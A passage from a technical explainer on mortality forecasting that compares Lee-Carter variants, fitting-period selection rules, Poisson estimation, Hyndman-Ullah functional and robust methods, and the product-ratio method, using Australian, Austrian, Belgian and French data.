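Matching total deaths can also give two solutions or none when some b(x) are negative, whereas the deviance always has a single minimum.

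The choice of adjustment makes less difference with ordinary data. In a 2006 study, Booth and colleagues found that matching life expectancy and matching the deaths at each age produced almost the same index for Australian data from 1921 to 2000.

### Measuring what the straight line costs

The adjusted index has a separate value for each year, but the forecast extends a straight line. The line passes through the average of the index, and its slope is the drift. Replacing the adjusted values in the model with the line's values shows how well the line would have described the past.

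Booth and colleagues sum the chi-squared statistic over all ages and years, once with the adjusted index and once with the straight line. The first sum is the base lack of fit, which comes from the Lee-Carter model itself. The second is the total lack of fit, which is normally larger.

The sums also depend on the numbers of years and parameters, so each must be divided by its degrees of freedom, the number of death rates minus the number of free parameters. With n age groups and m years there are nm rates. The base model has an a(x) and a b(x) for every age and, after the two constraints, m − 2 free values of the index, which leaves nm − 2n − (m − 2), or (n − 1)(m − 2). The straight-line model has only a level and a slope for each age, which leaves nm − 2n, or n(m − 2). For 19 age groups and the 32 years from 1968 to 1999, the base model has 540 degrees of freedom and the straight-line model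 has 570.

The first criterion is the ratio of the two averages:

R(S) = [total(S) / n(m − 2)] / [base(S) / (n − 1)(m − 2)]

If R(S) is close to 1, the straight line costs almost nothing. The second criterion looks only at the effect of adding year S to a period that starts in S + 1:

RD(S) = [(total(S) − total(S+1)) / n] / [(base(S) − base(S+1)) / (n − 1)]

Suppose that for 1968–1999 the base lack of fit were 1,080 and the total 1,425. The averages would be 2.0 and 2.5, and their ratio, R, would be 1.25. If adding 1967 raised the base by 36 and the total by 190, R would rise only to 1.37, because it averages 1967 with 32 years that fit better. RD, which uses only the increases, would be (190/19)/(36/18) = 5, making the break much easier to see.

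### Reading off 1968

Booth and colleagues fitted their model to 1968–1999 because both ratios supported 1968 as the starting year for the Australian data. Each year added before 1968 raised R(S), and RD(S) was much larger for 1967 and earlier years than for later years.

Booth, Maindonald and Smith call these criteria objective, but in the last step they judged from a graph where the ratios became "substantially smaller". They suggested that a formal test for a change in the series could replace this judgement. *Forecasting Mortality, Fertility, Migration and Population Data* (Hyndman, 2025), the manual of a widely available software package, offers both their rule and Bai's general statistical method for finding breaks.

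The year 1950 was among the worst starting points, with R(1950) close to the highest value for any year and RD(1950) also high. Starting in 1907 gave a lower R than starting in 1950, but almost entirely because the Lee-Carter model fitted the longer period worse, which raises the denominator of the ratio. A low R is therefore not enough to recommend a period. The model fitted the period from 1907 poorly compared with 1968–1999, both with the adjusted index and with the straight line.

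Booth and colleagues thought that 1950 was probably a poor start in other rich countries too, since the index for the G7 countries has a similar but milder bend. In a later study of ten countries, they applied the rule to data ending in 1985, separately for men and women. The starting years fell between 1962 and 1976 in every country. Australia's were 1968 for men and 1970 for women, so the break does not depend on the data for the 1990s.

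The rule can leave little data for fitting. In the same results, it chose a period shorter than 20 years for 17 of the 20 populations, and only ten years for Swedish men and Canadian women. The software that Hyndman describes now requires at least 20 years by default.

### A steadier age response

The rule uses only the index, but the shorter period also made b(x) steadier. To show this, Booth and colleagues had to rescale b(x), because its values always sum to 1 and so give each age's share of the decline but not how fast death rates fell. Multiplying b(x) by the average yearly change in the index gives B(x), the average yearly change in the log death rate at age x. In the three-age example the index falls by 0.4 a year, so B(x) is −0.20, −0.12 and −0.08. A value of −0.01 corresponds to a fall of about 1 per cent a year.

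The age pattern of decline in Australian death rates changed greatly across the periods 1907–49, 1950–67 and 1968–99. Rates fell fastest among children, especially in the last period. The decline among young adults slowed until it was close to zero after 1968, while the decline at older ages became much faster. A model fitted to the whole century would average these patterns and put too little of the future decline at the ages where most people die.

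Booth and colleagues then split 1968–1999 into three parts of about ten years and estimated b(x) for each. The three curves were fairly similar. They acknowledge that a straight index does not guarantee similar curves, but they expect them in rich countries because the pace and the age pattern of the decline changed at about the same time.

### The forecast for 2050

Booth and colleagues extended the index with a random walk with drift, starting from its fitted value in 1999. Lee and Miller had started from the observed death rates, but Booth and colleagues avoided this because it would carry any peculiarities of 1999 into every later year.

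Life expectancy in their forecast rises from 79.6 years in 1999 to 92.0 in 2050, with a 95 per cent interval from 85.1 to 99.8. The Australian Bureau of Statistics had projected 84.9 years for 2051, just below the interval. It assumed that the gains of 1986–96 would continue until 2002 and that the yearly gain would then fall gradually to zero in 2051. A Lee-Carter forecast fitted to 1950–1999 was also above the official projection, while one fitted to 1907–1999 was below it until 2027 and above it afterwards.

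The interval extends further upwards than downwards, the reverse of Lee and Carter's interval for the United States. This may be because the Australian data stop at 85 and over, whereas Lee and Carter extended their death rates to ages 105–109. The usual way to close such a life table is to take 1 divided by the death rate of the oldest group as the remaining life expectancy at 85. A rate of 0.10 then gives 10 years, 0.08 gives 12.5 and 0.06 gives 16.7, so equal falls in the rate add more and more years. If Booth and colleagues closed their table this way, the upper limit of 99.8 is probably too high, and the central forecast may be somewhat too high as well.

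Booth, Maindonald and Smith report in *Applying Lee-Carter under conditions of variable mortality decline*, the published version of their study, that their changes halved the forecast error for Australia. As a further test, the table gives gains in life expectancy since 1999. The actual figures are averages for men and women from the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Life expectancy, 2022–2024* (2025), each covering three years centred on the year shown. The other two columns are approximations that assume the forecast rises evenly to 2050 and the official yearly gain shrinks evenly after 2002.

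| Year | Forecast from 1968–1999 | Official projection | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 2012 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| 2019 | 4.9 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 2023 | 5.8 | 4.1 | 3.8 |

The forecast did well for about a decade, while the official projection was too low. But between 2012 and 2019 life expectancy rose by only about 0.15 years annually, compared with the 0.24 that the forecast implied, so the forecast was almost a year too high before the pandemic. COVID-19 widened the gap, causing more than 10,000 deaths in Australia in 2022, and life expectancy fell for the first time since the mid-1990s.

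For 2023 the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's *Life expectancy across population groups* gives 83.0 years for both sexes combined, against a forecast of about 85.4. The observed figure is still well inside the 95 per cent interval, which by then extends roughly four years below the central forecast. But reaching 92.0 in 2050 would now require a gain of about 0.33 years annually, more than Australia has averaged over any ten-year period since 1989. Mortality is falling again, at least for now. According to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Deaths, Australia, 2025* (2026), the age-standardised death rate fell by 2.4 per cent in 2025.

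### What the first term leaves out

Booth and colleagues plotted the residuals for 1968–1999 by age and year and found a diagonal band, a sign that the SVD terms the Lee-Carter model drops are not pure error.

People born in the same year move diagonally through such a chart, so a diagonal band suggests a cohort effect, in which some generations have unusually high or low death rates throughout their lives. But the Australian band was too steep to be purely a cohort effect, because it climbed through the ages faster than people grow older. Booth and colleagues called it a cohort-period effect, a mixture of influences on particular generations and particular years.

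They added a second term to capture it:

ln m(x,t) = a(x) + b₁(x)k₁(t) + b₂(x)k₂(t) + e(x,t)

Booth, Maindonald and Smith ran a new SVD on the residuals instead of taking the second term of the original SVD, because adjusting k₁(t) had changed the residuals. They kept the first term of the new SVD and adjusted k₂(t) to the deaths at each age, as before. Most of the diagonal pattern disappeared, but some clusters remained even after they added a third term in the same way.

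The second term improves the fit but is hard to forecast. In an SVD, its yearly values are uncorrelated with those of the first term, so if the first index is nearly a straight line, the second has almost no overall trend within the fitting period and has to curve.

In the second version of the three-age example, the second index is 1, −1, −1, 1. Its drift is zero, so a random walk with drift predicts 1 for year 5. A curve through the four points gives 5, and a return to the middle of the period gives −1. These predictions change the forecast log death rate of the young by 0.02, 0.10 and −0.02 respectively. Nothing in the data shows which is right, and Booth and colleagues left the second term out of their forecast. Hyndman and Ullah later built a method that forecasts several terms.

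### What a short fitting period costs

The forecast for 2050 is 51 years ahead but is based on only 32 years of data. Booth and colleagues presented it as an illustration and advised against forecasting more than 32 years ahead from this fitting period.

The formula for the uncertainty of the index supports that limit. With 31 yearly changes, the variance after h years is proportional to h + h²/31, where h comes from the shocks and h²/31 from the error in the drift. The two terms are equal after 31 years. After 51 years, the error in the drift accounts for 62 per cent of the variance, compared with 36 per cent for a forecast based on all 92 yearly changes since 1907.

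The interval from the short period is nevertheless narrower at first, because the rule selects years in which the index stays close to its line, which makes the estimated shocks small. The period from 1907 gives the widest interval in the early years of the forecast because the stagnation of the 1960s and the later acceleration count as random shocks. Booth and colleagues regard this as a fault of the long period, since those deviations were systematic. But the wider interval is useful to forecast users because, unlike the interval from 1968–1999, it allows for another stagnation. Australian progress did slow down after 2012.

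A good fit to past data also doesn't show that the chosen period will forecast best. *Mortality Models based on the Transform log(-log x)* (2015) warns against choosing a model by its fit, and adds that shorter periods tend to work better because they capture the most recent trend. That argument favours starting the fitting period late for a 15-year forecast, but a recent trend may be temporary, and the error from extending it grows with every year of a 50-year forecast.

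*Deepening Lee-Carter for longevity projections with uncertainty estimation* (2021) replaces the random walk with a more flexible neural network, but its long-run forecasts still depend on the starting year. Trained on data from 1960 to 2000, the network learned a steady decline in mortality. When the data started in 1950, it learned a curved decline, because mortality had fallen at a different pace in the 1950s. The study recommends starting in 1960.

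The error grows with the horizon because the forecast uses a random walk with drift. *A Solvency II-Based Framework for Pricing Structural Longevity Risk* (2026) instead uses a model whose trend settles at a long-run level. It estimates the trend from five periods, which start between 1970 and 2010 and all end in 2022, and holds the other parameters fixed. The long-run levels lie between 0.191 and 0.206, and the choice of period matters most in the first years of the projection. The stability of the long-run level depends on the assumption that the trend levels off.

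### Austria's moving windows

A year before the Australian study, Carter and Prskawetz had approached the choice of period by looking at b(x). They fitted the Lee-Carter model to Austrian death rates in 30 overlapping 24-year windows, from 1947–70 to 1976–99, separately for men and women.

The average age pattern and the index changed little from window to window, but b(x) changed a great deal. In the early windows mortality declined mainly at young and middle ages, and in the later ones the decline spread to old age. Carter and Prskawetz place the possible break around 1968, the year Booth and colleagues found in Australia.

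When the model was fitted to all 53 years, its life expectancy at birth was up to 0.4 years above or below the observed value. Fitting it to 24-year windows reduced the error by almost 0.3 years for women, but for men only the later windows helped. At age 60 the fit clearly improved for both sexes. Part of the improvement is automatic, because each window has its own a(x) and b(x) and covers fewer years.

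The choice of period had a large effect on the forecast for men:

| Life expectancy in 2050 | Fitted to 1947–1999 | Fitted to 1976–1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Women | about 88 | about 89 |
| Men | about 82 | about 85.5 |

The higher forecast for men rises above the 95 per cent interval around the lower one within about a decade. An interval calculated from one fitting period therefore reflects little of the error that comes from choosing the wrong period.

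Carter and Prskawetz drew no conclusion about which fitting period is best. Booth and colleagues attribute this to Carter and Prskawetz's approach, which does not consider whether the index follows a straight line and gives no rule for choosing a starting year from 30 different b(x) curves. The windows are still a good way to detect that b(x) is changing. *Mortality Forecasting using Factor Models* (2021) uses 44 windows to do this with United States data.

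### Estimating everything from the deaths

The Australian method uses the Poisson distribution only for k(t), after the SVD has fixed a(x) and b(x). Brouhns, Denuit and Vermunt (2002), in *A Poisson log-bilinear regression approach to the construction of projected lifetables*, estimated all three together from the deaths.

Their model gives the number of deaths at each age and year a Poisson distribution with average E(x,t) exp(a(x) + b(x)k(t)), where E(x,t) is the exposure in person-years. The maximum likelihood estimates are the values that maximise

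Σ { D(x,t)(a(x) + b(x)k(t)) − E(x,t) exp(a(x) + b(x)k(t)) }

summed over all ages and years. Standard regression software cannot do this because b(x) and k(t) are both unknown and multiply each other. Brouhns and colleagues therefore update one set of parameters at a time and hold the others fixed:

1. For each age, add to a(x) the sum over years of (D − D′), divided by the sum of D′.
2. For each year, add to k(t) the sum over ages of b(x)(D − D′), divided by the sum of b(x)²D′. Then subtract the mean so that the index sums to zero.
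3. For each age, add to b(x) the sum over years of k(t)(D − D′), divided by the sum of k(t)²D′.
4. Repeat until the expression above hardly increases any more, then rescale so that the b(x) sum to 1.

The fitted deaths D′ must be recalculated after every step. Step 2 is the Australian adjustment of the index. In year 1 of the three-age example, one such step changes k from 0.600 to 0.533, which matches the final value to three decimals. Brouhns and colleagues need no separate adjustment afterwards because they fit the whole model to deaths from the start.

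They compared their Poisson model with the SVD on Belgian data for 1960 to 1998 at ages 60 to 98. The SVD gives the erratic log death rates at the oldest of these ages as much weight as the rest. The Poisson model explained 91 per cent of the variation for both sexes, while the SVD explained 89 per cent for men and 90 per cent for women. Most of the gain came from ages above 90.

The Poisson model and the SVD gave similar forecasts. For men reaching 65 in 2005, remaining life expectancy was 16.4 years with the Poisson model and 16.5 with the SVD, and for women it was 21.7 and 22.0. The price of a pension of 1 a year for those men, at 4 per cent interest, was about half a per cent lower with the Poisson model. Changing the fitting method had a much smaller effect than changing the fitting period had in Austria.

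The Belgian study also reports the figures needed for the Australian test. Brouhns and colleagues fitted a version in which the index is a straight line, and its deviance for men was 12,677, against 6,395 for the full model. After dividing each deviance by its degrees of freedom, R is about 1.9 for men and about 1.4 for women. Life expectancy for Belgian men had stagnated much as it had in Australia, rising only from 67.2 to 67.8 years between 1959–63 and 1968–72.

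With a second term, the Poisson model explained 94 per cent of the change in men's death rates instead of 86 per cent, and 96 per cent of the change in women's instead of 91 per cent. Like Booth and colleagues, Brouhns and colleagues left the second term out, because a forecaster would have to extrapolate two indices that depend on each other.

Fitting by likelihood also lets forecasters measure the uncertainty of the estimates, which the SVD does not. Wang and Lu (2005), in *Modelling and forecasting mortality distributions in England and Wales*, did this for 1951 to 1990 by fitting a similar model to many artificial data sets. The estimates of a(x) were very stable, but those of b(x) and k(t) were considerably uncertain. The Australian interval for 2050 includes only the shocks and the error in the drift. It treats b(x) as known exactly, which is another reason it is too narrow.

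## France's war years: Hyndman and Ullah's smooth curves and robust fitting

Years when a war or an epidemic sharply raised deaths cause trouble for any method that forecasts from past data. Lee and Carter used a dummy variable for the 1918 influenza, and Lee and Miller started their data in 1950, which left out the influenza and both world wars. Hyndman and Ullah (2005) proposed a method that can use a long series but finds the exceptional years and removes their influence on the estimates. Their paper appeared in a journal in 2007 as *Robust forecasting of mortality and fertility rates*, with French mortality and Australian birth rates as its examples.

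Hyndman and Ullah also smooth each year's death rates over age as a first step, and they forecast several indices rather than Lee and Carter's one.

### One curve for each year

Forty-year-olds and 41-year-olds run almost the same risk of dying, so a sharp difference between their death rates in one year is probably chance. The Hyndman-Ullah method therefore regards the log death rates of a year as points scattered around a smooth curve over age, f(x,t):

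ln m(x,t) = f(x,t) + σ(x,t)ε(x,t)

A second equation splits the curve into an average and several components, each of which is an age response multiplied by an index:

f(x,t) = a(x) + b₁(x)k₁(t) + b₂(x)k₂(t) + … + b_J(x)k_J(t) + e(x,t)

The two equations have different errors. In the first, ε(x,t) is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ(x,t) scales it. Their product is the observation error, which arises because a finite number of people die. This error is about 10 per cent of the rate at an age with 100 deaths a year, and about 1 per cent at an age with 10,000.

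In the second equation, e(x,t) is the model error, the part of the smooth curve that the J components do not reproduce. If the death rate at age 30 is unusually high but the rates at 29 and 31 are normal, most of the excess counts as observation error. If the rates from 25 to 35 are all high, the curve itself rises, and any part of the rise that the components cannot reproduce is model error.

Lee and Carter's error term e(x,t) combines observational error and model error, and has the same variance at every age. With a single component and no smoothing, Hyndman and Ullah's equations reduce to Lee and Carter's.

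### Smoothing the rates

The smoothing uses a penalised regression spline, which is a curve made of short polynomial pieces that join without kinks. The computer chooses the curve that minimises

Σ w(x)(ln m(x,t) − f(x,t))² + penalty × roughness

where roughness measures how sharply the curve bends. With no penalty the curve would chase every point, and with a very large one it would become a straight line.

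The weight w(x) is 1 divided by the variance of the observation error, so it roughly equals the number of deaths at that age. If the log death rates at two neighbouring ages are −9.0, from 25 deaths, and −8.8, from 100 deaths, a curve that is nearly flat there passes close to (25 × −9.0 + 100 × −8.8)/125 = −8.84.

Above a chosen age the curve may only rise. Without this constraint, a year with unusually few deaths among a handful of 99-year-olds could produce a curve with a lower death rate at 99 than at 97. Hyndman's documentation for *smooth_spline* describes a default setting that raises age to the power 0.4 before smoothing. On that scale the first year of life takes up about a sixth of the distance from 0 to 100, and the years from 50 to 100 only a quarter, so the curve can follow the steep fall in death rates after birth.

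The method smooths over age but not over time, because wars begin and end abruptly. Smoothing across years would spread the deaths of 1914 into 1913.

The method does not use the number of deaths after this step. Its later calculations give every age equal weight, and it does not adjust the index to match total deaths or life expectancy.

### Several indices instead of one

The ordinary version averages the smooth curves over all years to get a(x), subtracts this average from each curve, and finds the components by functional principal component analysis, the counterpart for curves of the SVD. As with the SVD, the components come in order of importance. The software works with the curves' values at single ages, so in practice the calculation is very close to an SVD of the smoothed table.

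Booth, Maindonald and Smith left their second index out of the forecast because it was hard to extrapolate. The Hyndman-Ullah method keeps such indices and fits a time series model to each. It chooses each model by automatically comparing many candidates, but the indices are still hard to extrapolate.

The forecaster must also choose J, the number of components. According to Vilar, Raña and Aneiros (2016), in *Using robust FPCA to identify outliers in functional time series*, Hyndman and Ullah chose the J with the smallest integrated squared forecast error, which is the squared error summed over all ages in forecasts of years held back from the fit. Hyndman and Booth later found that the forecasts hardly depend on J as long as it is large enough. This makes sense if the later indices are mostly noise around zero, because a good time series model then forecasts values near zero. Shang, Booth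 and Hyndman (2011), in *Point and interval forecasts of mortality rates and life expectancy*, set J at 6, which they considered more than any of their data needed.

Hyndman and Ullah forecast each index with exponential smoothing, a family of models that update the estimated level and trend every year and give older years less and less influence. Using ARIMA models instead made only a marginal difference. The random walk with drift does not discount old years, so when it is fitted to the whole Swedish series, the index for 1751 affects the drift as much as the index for the latest year.

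As Hyndman explains in *Demographic forecasting using functional data analysis*, each index gets its own model because the indices are uncorrelated by construction. A joint model would need many more parameters. If each of six indices depended on the previous year's values of all six, there would be 36 coefficients, plus constants, to estimate from perhaps 50 or 100 years of data.

But "uncorrelated" refers to values in the same year. Consider two indices over eight years:

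| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| k₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The correlation between k₁ and k₂ is exactly zero, yet each year's k₂ equals the previous year's k₁. Modelling k₂ alone ignores this connection. Shang (2019), in *A robust functional time series forecasting method*, models the indices jointly to capture such delayed correlations, and also accounts for dependence between years when finding the components. This improved forecasts of daily ozone curves. It is less clear whether it would help with mortality, since a mortality series has only one curve a year.

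The forecast for age x and horizon h puts the pieces back together:

a(x) + b₁(x)k₁(T+h) + … + b_J(x)k_J(T+h)

where T is the jump-off year. The forecast starts from fitted rates, so it can have a jump-off error like the one Lee and Miller found.

### Adding up the uncertainty

The variance of the forecast log death rate has four parts:

- the error in the estimated average curve a(x),
- the forecast variance of each index multiplied by b(x)², summed over the components,
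- the variance of the model error at that age,
- the variance of the observation error at that age.

They add up because the method assumes that they are unrelated. The table gives invented values for two ages that differ only in their number of deaths:

| Source of variance | Age with 100 deaths a year | Age with 10,000 deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Average curve | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Indices | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
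| Model error | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| Observation error | 0.0100 | 0.0001 |
| Total | 0.0235 | 0.0136 |
| Standard deviation | 0.153 | 0.117 |

An 80 per cent interval extends 1.28 standard deviations either way. At the age with few deaths, the interval runs from 18 per cent below the central rate to 22 per cent above it. At the other age, it runs from 14 per cent below to 16 per cent above.

Shang and colleagues used French data to show how much the extra terms matter. They calculated 80 per cent forecast intervals one year ahead for every year from 1975 to 2004 and counted how many of the observed log death rates fell inside them. Their intervals for the older methods included the variance of the single index and of the model's residuals.

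| Method | French men | French women |
|---|---|---|
| Lee-Carter | 12% | 10% |
| Lee-Miller | 24% | 37% |
| Hyndman-Ullah | 68% | 72% |

The Hyndman-Ullah intervals are still too narrow for individual ages, perhaps partly because the formula treats the age responses as known exactly. For the life expectancy of French men, the intervals were too wide, since they contained the actual value in all 30 years. The data for this fit started in 1816 and included the wars, which probably made the estimated shocks large.

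### What one war year does to the age response

A war or an epidemic in the middle of the data doesn't change the drift of a random walk, but it can still ruin a forecast by distorting b(x). Suppose that in the three-age example the index falls from 0.6 to −0.6 over seven years, in steps of 0.2, and the age responses are the usual 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In year 4 a war multiplies the death rate of the young by 2.7, which raises its log by about 1, but doesn't affect the other groups.

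An ordinary principal component analysis of these seven years gives age responses of about 0.79, 0.13 and 0.09. The single war year is the largest movement in the table, so the first component mostly describes the war. The forecasts then go wrong at the ages that the war did not touch:

| Yearly fall in the log death rate | Young | Middle | Old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual peacetime trend | 0.100 | 0.060 | 0.040 |
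| Forecast from ordinary components | 0.110 | 0.018 | 0.012 |

After ten years, the forecast death rate for old people is about a third too high. Adding more components would capture some of what the first one misses, but the forecaster would have to extrapolate several indices that all contain a spike.

Li and Chan's search for outliers would not have prevented this, because they worked on the finished index, after the SVD had estimated b(x) from all years, including the exceptional ones.

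### Components that follow the majority of years

The robust version of the method changes the centre and the components so that a minority of years cannot dominate them. According to *Forecasting mortality rates with functional signatures* (2024), it replaces the mean curve with the L1-median. This is the curve with the smallest total distance to all the yearly curves. For data at a single age, it is the ordinary median. If the log death rate of 20-year-olds was −6 in nine years and −2 in a war year, the mean would be −5.6 and the median −6. Converted to a rate, the mean is about 50% higher than the death rate in a normal year.

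The Hyndman-Ullah method finds its components by projection pursuit. Any age pattern defines a direction, and projecting the yearly curves onto it gives one score per year. Ordinary principal component analysis finds the direction in which the scores have the largest variance, and projection pursuit replaces variance with a measure of spread that a few extreme values cannot inflate.

The measure here is the first quartile of the differences between all pairs of scores, times a constant. Seven years make 21 pairs, and the quartile is the sixth-smallest difference. The war year appears in only six of the pairs, all with large differences, so it has no effect on the result. The table compares the direction that the ordinary analysis chose with the peacetime trend (without the constant, which is the same for both):

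| Direction | Standard deviation of scores | First quartile of differences |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary first component | 0.443 | 0.224 |
| Peacetime trend | 0.406 | 0.247 |

By the standard deviation the ordinary component wins, and by the quartile the peacetime trend does.

Trying every possible direction would take too long, so the algorithm tests only those that run from the median curve through one of the yearly curves (Majewska and Trzpiot, 2017, *Robust approach to life expectancy projection*). After finding the best one, it removes that component from all the curves and searches what remains for the next.

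### Finding the outlying years

These robust components are only a first draft. Their purpose is to show which years do not fit, so that the method can drop those years and estimate the components again in the usual way. The steps, as Vilar and colleagues set them out, are:

1. Reproduce each year's curve as closely as possible from the robust components.
2. Square the error at every age and add up the squares over all ages. This is the integrated squared error, v(t).
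3. Find the median of v(t) over all years, s.
4. Give year t a weight of 1 if v(t) is less than s + λ√s, and 0 otherwise.
5. Re-estimate the components from the years with a weight of 1.

A larger λ makes the method reject fewer years. Shang gives the reasoning for λ = 3. If the errors are normally distributed, v(t) follows a chi-squared distribution, whose variance is twice its mean. Its standard deviation is then about √(2s), so the limit lies 3/√2 = 2.12 standard deviations above s. A normal variable falls below that limit 98.3 per cent of the time, so the rule would wrongly reject about two years in a series of 110 ordinary ones.

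That calculation holds only for errors with a variance of 1, and errors in log death rates are far smaller. If the typical error is 0.05 at each of 100 single ages, s is 100 × 0.0025 = 0.25 and the limit is 0.25 + 3 × 0.5 = 1.75. This limit is seven times the median, so the rule rejects hardly any ordinary years.

A war that raises the log death rate by 1.5 more than the components can reproduce at ages 20 to 39 adds 20 × 2.25 = 45 to v(t), so the method drops that year. An influenza winter that leaves an error of 0.1 at ages 70 to 99 adds only 0.3, so the year stays in the data. This is sensible because bad winters recur, and the forecast interval should allow for them. But the 98.3 per cent figure is not a reliable guide to how often the rule will reject an ordinary year.

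For the final forecast, the method treats the outlying years as missing values in each index's series. It fits the time series model to the remaining years, so the wars affect neither the trend nor the estimated size of the shocks.

### Which French years stand out

For French men from 1900 to 2009, Hyndman plots each year as a point using its scores on the first two robust components. Most years form a dense band, and only 1914 to 1919 and 1940 to 1945 lie apart from it. In 1918 and 1919, the influenza pandemic coincided with the end of the war and its aftermath.

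The exact list of flagged years depends on the rule. One rule Hyndman applies to the plot, the bagplot, draws a boundary that would enclose 99 per cent of the points if they were normally distributed. It does not flag 1941 or 1942. Another rule draws a boundary around the regions where the points are densest. It flags only 1919 and 1943 when the boundary is set to enclose 99 per cent of the points, and eleven years when it is set to enclose 90 per cent.

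A weakness of the density rule is that it leaves out a fixed share of the years whether or not anything unusual happened. Majewska and Trzpiot applied it at 95 per cent to British death rates at ages 55 to 100, separately for men and women and for 1922–1960 and 1961–1990. They found two outliers in each of the four samples, including 1989 for women. Five per cent of 39 or 30 years is between one and two. The threshold on v(t), by contrast, can flag many years or none.

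Using robust components changes which years a search flags as outliers. *S FPCA mortality example*, a script for a related robust method, applies one cut-off to a series that includes the Crimean and Franco-Prussian Wars. With robust components, the script flags 16 years: 1855, 1871, 1914 to 1919, 1940, and 1942 to 1948. With ordinary components, it flags only 1914, 1915 and 1943 to 1948. The ordinary components adapt to the war years and can reproduce many of them, so the errors in 1916 to 1919 look small and the script misses those years.

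Vilar and colleagues point out that the threshold rule ignores the order of the years. It measures how well the components reproduce a curve, so it can miss a curve that is unusual only in light of the years before it. If every death rate in 1990 had returned to its 1970 level for a single year, the components would fit 1990 well and v(t) would be small. In their simulations, methods that first predict each curve from its neighbours in time detected outliers much better when the data were strongly dependent over time, as death rates are.

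### How well the method forecast French mortality

Hyndman and Ullah reported that their forecasts of French mortality were better than those from the Lee-Carter method and several of its variants. Shang and colleagues later tested a larger set of methods on France and 13 other countries. They fitted each method to data up to 1974, forecast 1975, added a year and forecast again, until they had forecast 2004. Hyndman was one of the three authors, so this is not an outside check, but it covers more versions. The French mean absolute errors one year ahead were:

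| Method and start of fitting period | Log death rates, men | Log death rates, women | Life expectancy, men | Life expectancy, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee-Carter, 1816 | 0.450 | 0.517 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Lee-Miller, 1950 | 0.054 | 0.066 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Booth-Maindonald-Smith, chosen by rule | 0.102 | 0.131 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Hyndman-Ullah, 1816 | 0.064 | 0.058 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Hyndman-Ullah, 1950 | 0.050 | 0.059 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
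| Robust Hyndman-Ullah, 1816 | 0.115 | 0.109 | 1.03 | 0.95 |
| Robust Hyndman-Ullah, 1950 | 0.061 | 0.063 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The Hyndman-Ullah method was far more accurate than the original Lee-Carter method on log death rates. Much of that gap comes from fitting Lee-Carter to data from 1816 and from its jump-off error, since the Lee-Miller version, which also uses a single index, did about as well as Hyndman-Ullah. Lee-Miller was clearly better at forecasting male life expectancy. The Hyndman-Ullah forecast fitted from 1816 was too low in all 30 years, by half a year on average. The method neither adjusts the index nor starts from observed rates, so its fit is not constrained to match life expectancy.

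The robust version did worse than the ordinary one in every French column, except for a tie for women's life expectancy from 1950. Shang and colleagues found the same on average over the 14 countries, for both sexes and both measures, and the gap was largest with long fitting periods. They do not explain why, but a robust method fits the majority of years, and 134 of the 159 years in the first French fit came before 1950, when infections killed many children. The low death rates of the 1960s and 1970s were the exception, although they were the best guide to 1975.

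When the data start in 1950, they include no world war to remove, and the two versions nearly agree. The test also has no war or pandemic close to a jump-off year, where a distorted year harms the forecast most. It therefore shows that robust fitting can make forecasts from a long series less accurate, but gives little evidence about whether it helps after a recent shock.

Majewska and Trzpiot reached the opposite conclusion for Britain, where the robust Hyndman-Ullah method had the smallest errors of seven models. They did not test the ordinary Hyndman-Ullah method, so their results don't separate the effect of robust fitting from that of smoothing and extra components. Three of their errors for British men (0.388, 0.183 and 0.110) are identical to ones that Shang and colleagues had published for Australian men, so their table probably contains a mistake.

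### Giving recent years more weight

Hyndman and Shang proposed another answer to the problem of old data in 2009. Instead of a weight of 0 or 1, every year gets a weight that shrinks geometrically with its distance from the last year of data, n:

w(t) = λ(1 − λ)^(n−t)

This λ, which is unrelated to the one in the threshold rule, lies between 0 and 1 and is estimated from the data. The weights apply to both the average curve and the age responses. If λ is 0.05, a year counts half as much as one 13 or 14 years later. In data that end in 2009, the year 1914 has less than a hundredth of the weight of the last year, so the First World War has almost no effect on the estimates, even without a rule for outliers. The weighting also keeps the many years before 1950 from outweighing the recent ones, a problem that the robust version makes worse.

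For France, with data from 1816, the weighted version had errors of 0.050 for men and 0.055 for women in log death rates, and of 0.29 and 0.15 years in life expectancy. All four errors were smaller than the unweighted version's with the same data. Across the 14 countries, the weighted version was more accurate than the unweighted one on log death rates in 26 of 28 populations.

Shang and colleagues attribute part of the gain to a smaller jump-off error, because the last year has the greatest weight. That would explain why the advantage was gone in forecasts ten years ahead, when the trend matters more than the starting point. A recent war or epidemic would also get a large weight, so this version would not protect the forecast from its effects, as the robust one might.

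### Keeping forecasts for men and women together

All the methods described so far handle men and women separately or combine them in one table. Hyndman notes that the models for the first one or two indices are typically non-stationary, meaning that the series, like a random walk, has no fixed level to return to. Separate forecasts for the two sexes will therefore normally diverge, for the same reason that separate forecasts for two ages do.

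Suppose that at some age the death rate is 0.0183 for men and 0.0101 for women, a ratio of 1.8. If the log death rate falls by 0.015 a year for men and 0.020 for women, the ratio reaches 3.0 after 100 years. It would keep growing without limit if the forecast were extended.

Hyndman, Booth and Yasmeen published a remedy in 2013, the product-ratio method. It converts the two smoothed death rates at each age into a product and a ratio:

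p(x,t) = √(men's rate × women's rate)

r(x,t) = √(men's rate / women's rate)

In the example p is 0.0136 and r is 1.35. Multiplying p by r gives the men's death rate, and dividing p by r gives the women's. The log of p is the average of the men's and women's log rates, and the log of r is half the difference between them. The forecaster applies the Hyndman-Ullah method to both series, but allows only stationary time series models for the indices of r. Forecasts from these models return to a fixed average, so the ratio of men's to women's death rates settles at a level typical of the fitting period while p continues to fall.

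The two series also tend to be nearly uncorrelated, so it is reasonable to forecast them separately and add their variances. Men's and women's rates themselves are strongly correlated, because the same winters and medical advances affect both.

In its developers' tests, the product-ratio method made forecasts much more accurate for men and slightly less accurate for women than separate Hyndman-Ullah forecasts. But it makes the strong assumption that the ratio between men's and women's death rates will return to its past average. If the gap between the sexes is narrowing for lasting reasons, such as a convergence in smoking habits, the forecast will widen it again.

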